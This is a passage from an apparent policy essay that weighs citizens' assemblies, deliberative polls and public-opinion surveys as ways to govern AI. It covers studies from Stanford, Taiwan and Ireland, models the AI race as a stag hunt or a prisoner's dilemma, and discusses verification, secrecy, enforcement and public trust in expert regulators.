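Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. Because opinions can also shift with the news, the organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. The groups are fairly small, so if about half of each national group supports a proposal, a gap of up to nine percentage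 points between them could easily be chance. For the Colorado groups, the figure is about 18.

A month later the lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalises anything. A competent regulator might well have reached the same conclusions. In an earlier forum on chatbots, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that users and non-users generally moved towards each other's views. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to agree with the people around them.

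Assemblies on AI have mostly been small. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 residents made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control, according to *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The government statistics office had supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

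A random group of 40 people can differ from the public by chance. If 60% of the public would support a rule after hearing the arguments, about 13% of such groups would not produce a majority for it. That would almost never happen with a random group of several hundred, but its members could still be unrepresentative, since people who accept invitations to take part are probably more interested in politics than people who ignore them.

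Taiwan held the assembly most relevant to dispersed misuse. In 2024 criminals were using AI to fake celebrities' endorsements in fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and then chose 447 people who were representative of the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the rest of the group. Tang says that 85% of the members agreed to the final package and the others could live with it, that several parties in the legislature backed it, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang ran the process, so this is not an independent account, and the fall may have had other causes. But the members did propose workable rules against a real form of AI misuse, and legislators acted on them.

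That is unusual. California began a two-stage public consultation on AI and work in May 2026. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* quotes an order requiring agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives them wide discretion to ignore them. Companies have mostly treated public input as research. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore recalls that in 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans and found it less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

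### What these studies leave open

These groups discussed what they wanted from a technology, a question with no correct answer to check against. None of them had to estimate how likely a man-made epidemic is, or whether a model could help someone cause one. So the studies suggest that ordinary people can weigh values sensibly once somebody has explained the facts, but don't show that people can work out the facts themselves. In forecasting contests, the public has done worse than experts.

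Members also depend on whoever explains the facts. The 2025 forum on agents was a collaboration with companies that included Meta and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing papers for balance, but some of them also served as the experts who answered questions. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council that would depend on experts even more. Its 100 members of the public would train for three months on material compiled by experts in government and industry, then select sets of principles for AI systems without drafting any. Such a council might choose whatever its teachers preferred.

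A control group can show that deliberation changed people's minds, but not whether a slanted briefing caused the change. Organisers could test for this by running two assemblies on the same question, one briefed by supporters of strict control and the other by advocates of openness. If both reached similar conclusions, it would be much harder to say that the experts had decided for them. The Cambridge review board had a simpler protection, since it heard both sides and could hire its own consultants.

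### The race as a stag hunt

The most ambitious proposed use for an assembly is to help slow the AI race. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the race to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if everyone stays at their post. Each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gets by racing on.

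Whether the hunters cooperate depends on how much they trust one another. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6, and holding back while a rival races is worth nothing. A company should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59%, so it races. If inspections raise each rival's likelihood to 95%, the chance becomes 77% and the company holds back. That is why Landemore and Tang think assurance could work without a world government to punish defectors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes a similar problem, in which every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

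But the race may not be a stag hunt. A hunter who leaves gets the same hare whatever the others do, whereas a country that races while its rivals hold back may gain far more than it would if they all raced. If that advantage is worth 12 in the example, inspections make cheating more attractive, because the cheater knows that nobody else is racing. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the players need penalties as well as trust. President Trump seems to see it this way, having said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Which game it is therefore depends largely on how dangerous advanced AI is, and experts disagree about that.

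Landemore and Tang argue that technical verification isn't enough, even in a stag hunt. The evaluators work at the companies' invitation and apply thresholds that the companies define, so a competitor has little reason to believe the result, and a rival government has even less. They want a global citizens' assembly to serve as a witness that every side finds credible. It would represent humanity's diversity and answer to no company or national government.

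The assembly's members couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they would depend on evaluators too. They could contribute most by choosing the evaluators and setting the thresholds. Randomly chosen people would at least command no armed forces, unlike some members of the board that oversees nuclear inspectors. The US government might still doubt that Chinese members felt free to contradict their own government. The assembly could report on what companies and states do, but not on what a stranger does with a downloaded model, so it would help against dispersed misuse mainly by giving hospitals and utilities more time to prepare.

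### Speed, secrecy and enforcement

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, while the Cambridge board took four months to reach a decision. An assembly is too slow to handle emergencies, but *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it doesn't have to, because its job is to say what society values and how much risk to accept. That seldom involves diagnosing an urgent technical incident. For example, members could decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before officials may suspend a model, and officials could then apply the rule overnight.

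Landemore also has a plan for getting a first answer quickly. AI systems would ask their hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and never to do, and would draft a statement of principles within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could amend or replace it. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since the users may not represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it studied. A larger difficulty is that AI companies would be running a consultation about limits on themselves.

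The need for secrecy is harder to overcome. If each of 40 members had an independent 1% chance of leaking a dangerous detail, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. Members could avoid most such details by deciding only general rules, which the National Research Council thought people could debate openly. But they would still have to trust someone's summary of how dangerous the secret evidence was.

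The objection about enforcement seems the most serious. Landemore compares her global principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint research and chips, but concedes that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. No country seems likely to deny chips to the United States. The Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and there may not be that long to act on AI. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about the companies' own plan for evaluators in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because governments can impose serious penalties. An assembly would need the backing of a legislature or a treaty.

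### Whom people want in charge

Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain much of the range. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law against it, let alone a particular regulator. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged, but that it remains unsettled what kind of regulation to adopt and who should be in charge of it.

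A question that includes a trade-off is more informative. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, far more than wanted the government or the companies to run them. This shows strong support for experts as testers, but the question didn't cover whether they should have the final say.

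Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89% in India and 44% in the United States. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do it, 37% the United States and 27% China. If an American authority controlled the world's access to AI, many of the people it affected would therefore distrust it from the start. Pew conducted the survey before the June 2026 directive.

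### When people accept experts' decisions

Many people tell pollsters they like the idea of expert rule. Pew asked people in 24 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, decide what they think is best for the country. In its 2024 report, a median of 58% called this a good way to govern. But a median of 77% said the same of representative democracy, so many respondents must have approved of both. They may want experts to have more influence but still want the power to dismiss them.

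It is also easier to approve of an arrangement in a survey than to obey it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents. Belief that the authorities were legitimate was a better predictor of whether residents said they obeyed the law than fear of punishment was, and this belief depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly. A DNA company that has to turn away customers may likewise cooperate more readily if it is given reasons and a hearing, even when the decision goes against it.

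People may understand a danger and still not cooperate with the authorities. Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, surveyed residents of Monrovia, Liberia's capital, during the Ebola epidemic. People who distrusted the government understood Ebola's symptoms and how it spread about as well as everyone else, but were less likely to take precautions or follow social distancing rules. Better explanations from experts would probably not have persuaded them. The survey can't prove that distrust caused the behaviour, but it is evidence that ignorance isn't the only reason people resist experts.

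Taking part in a decision may help people accept it. In a randomised experiment in Swedish schools, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2012) found that personal involvement in a decision did most to make pupils regard it as legitimate. But an assembly involves only its members. Everyone else has to accept the judgement of 40 or 400 strangers, much as they would have to accept a panel of experts' judgement. Ireland has dealt with this by holding referendums. In 2017 an assembly of randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the next year 66% of voters approved the constitutional change that allowed it. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

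All these surveys measure acceptance, including those that use the word "legitimacy". If 58% of people like the idea of rule by experts, the other 42% can still ask what gives experts the right to rule. The same question applies to an assembly, since nobody elected its members and voters can't remove them. A legislature could give either body a limited mandate, which might be rightful but unpopular. Suppose an agency lawfully withdrew a chatbot that millions of people used every day. The users' anger wouldn't remove the agency's right to do so, but if many of them switched to an open-weight model, the withdrawal would achieve much less.
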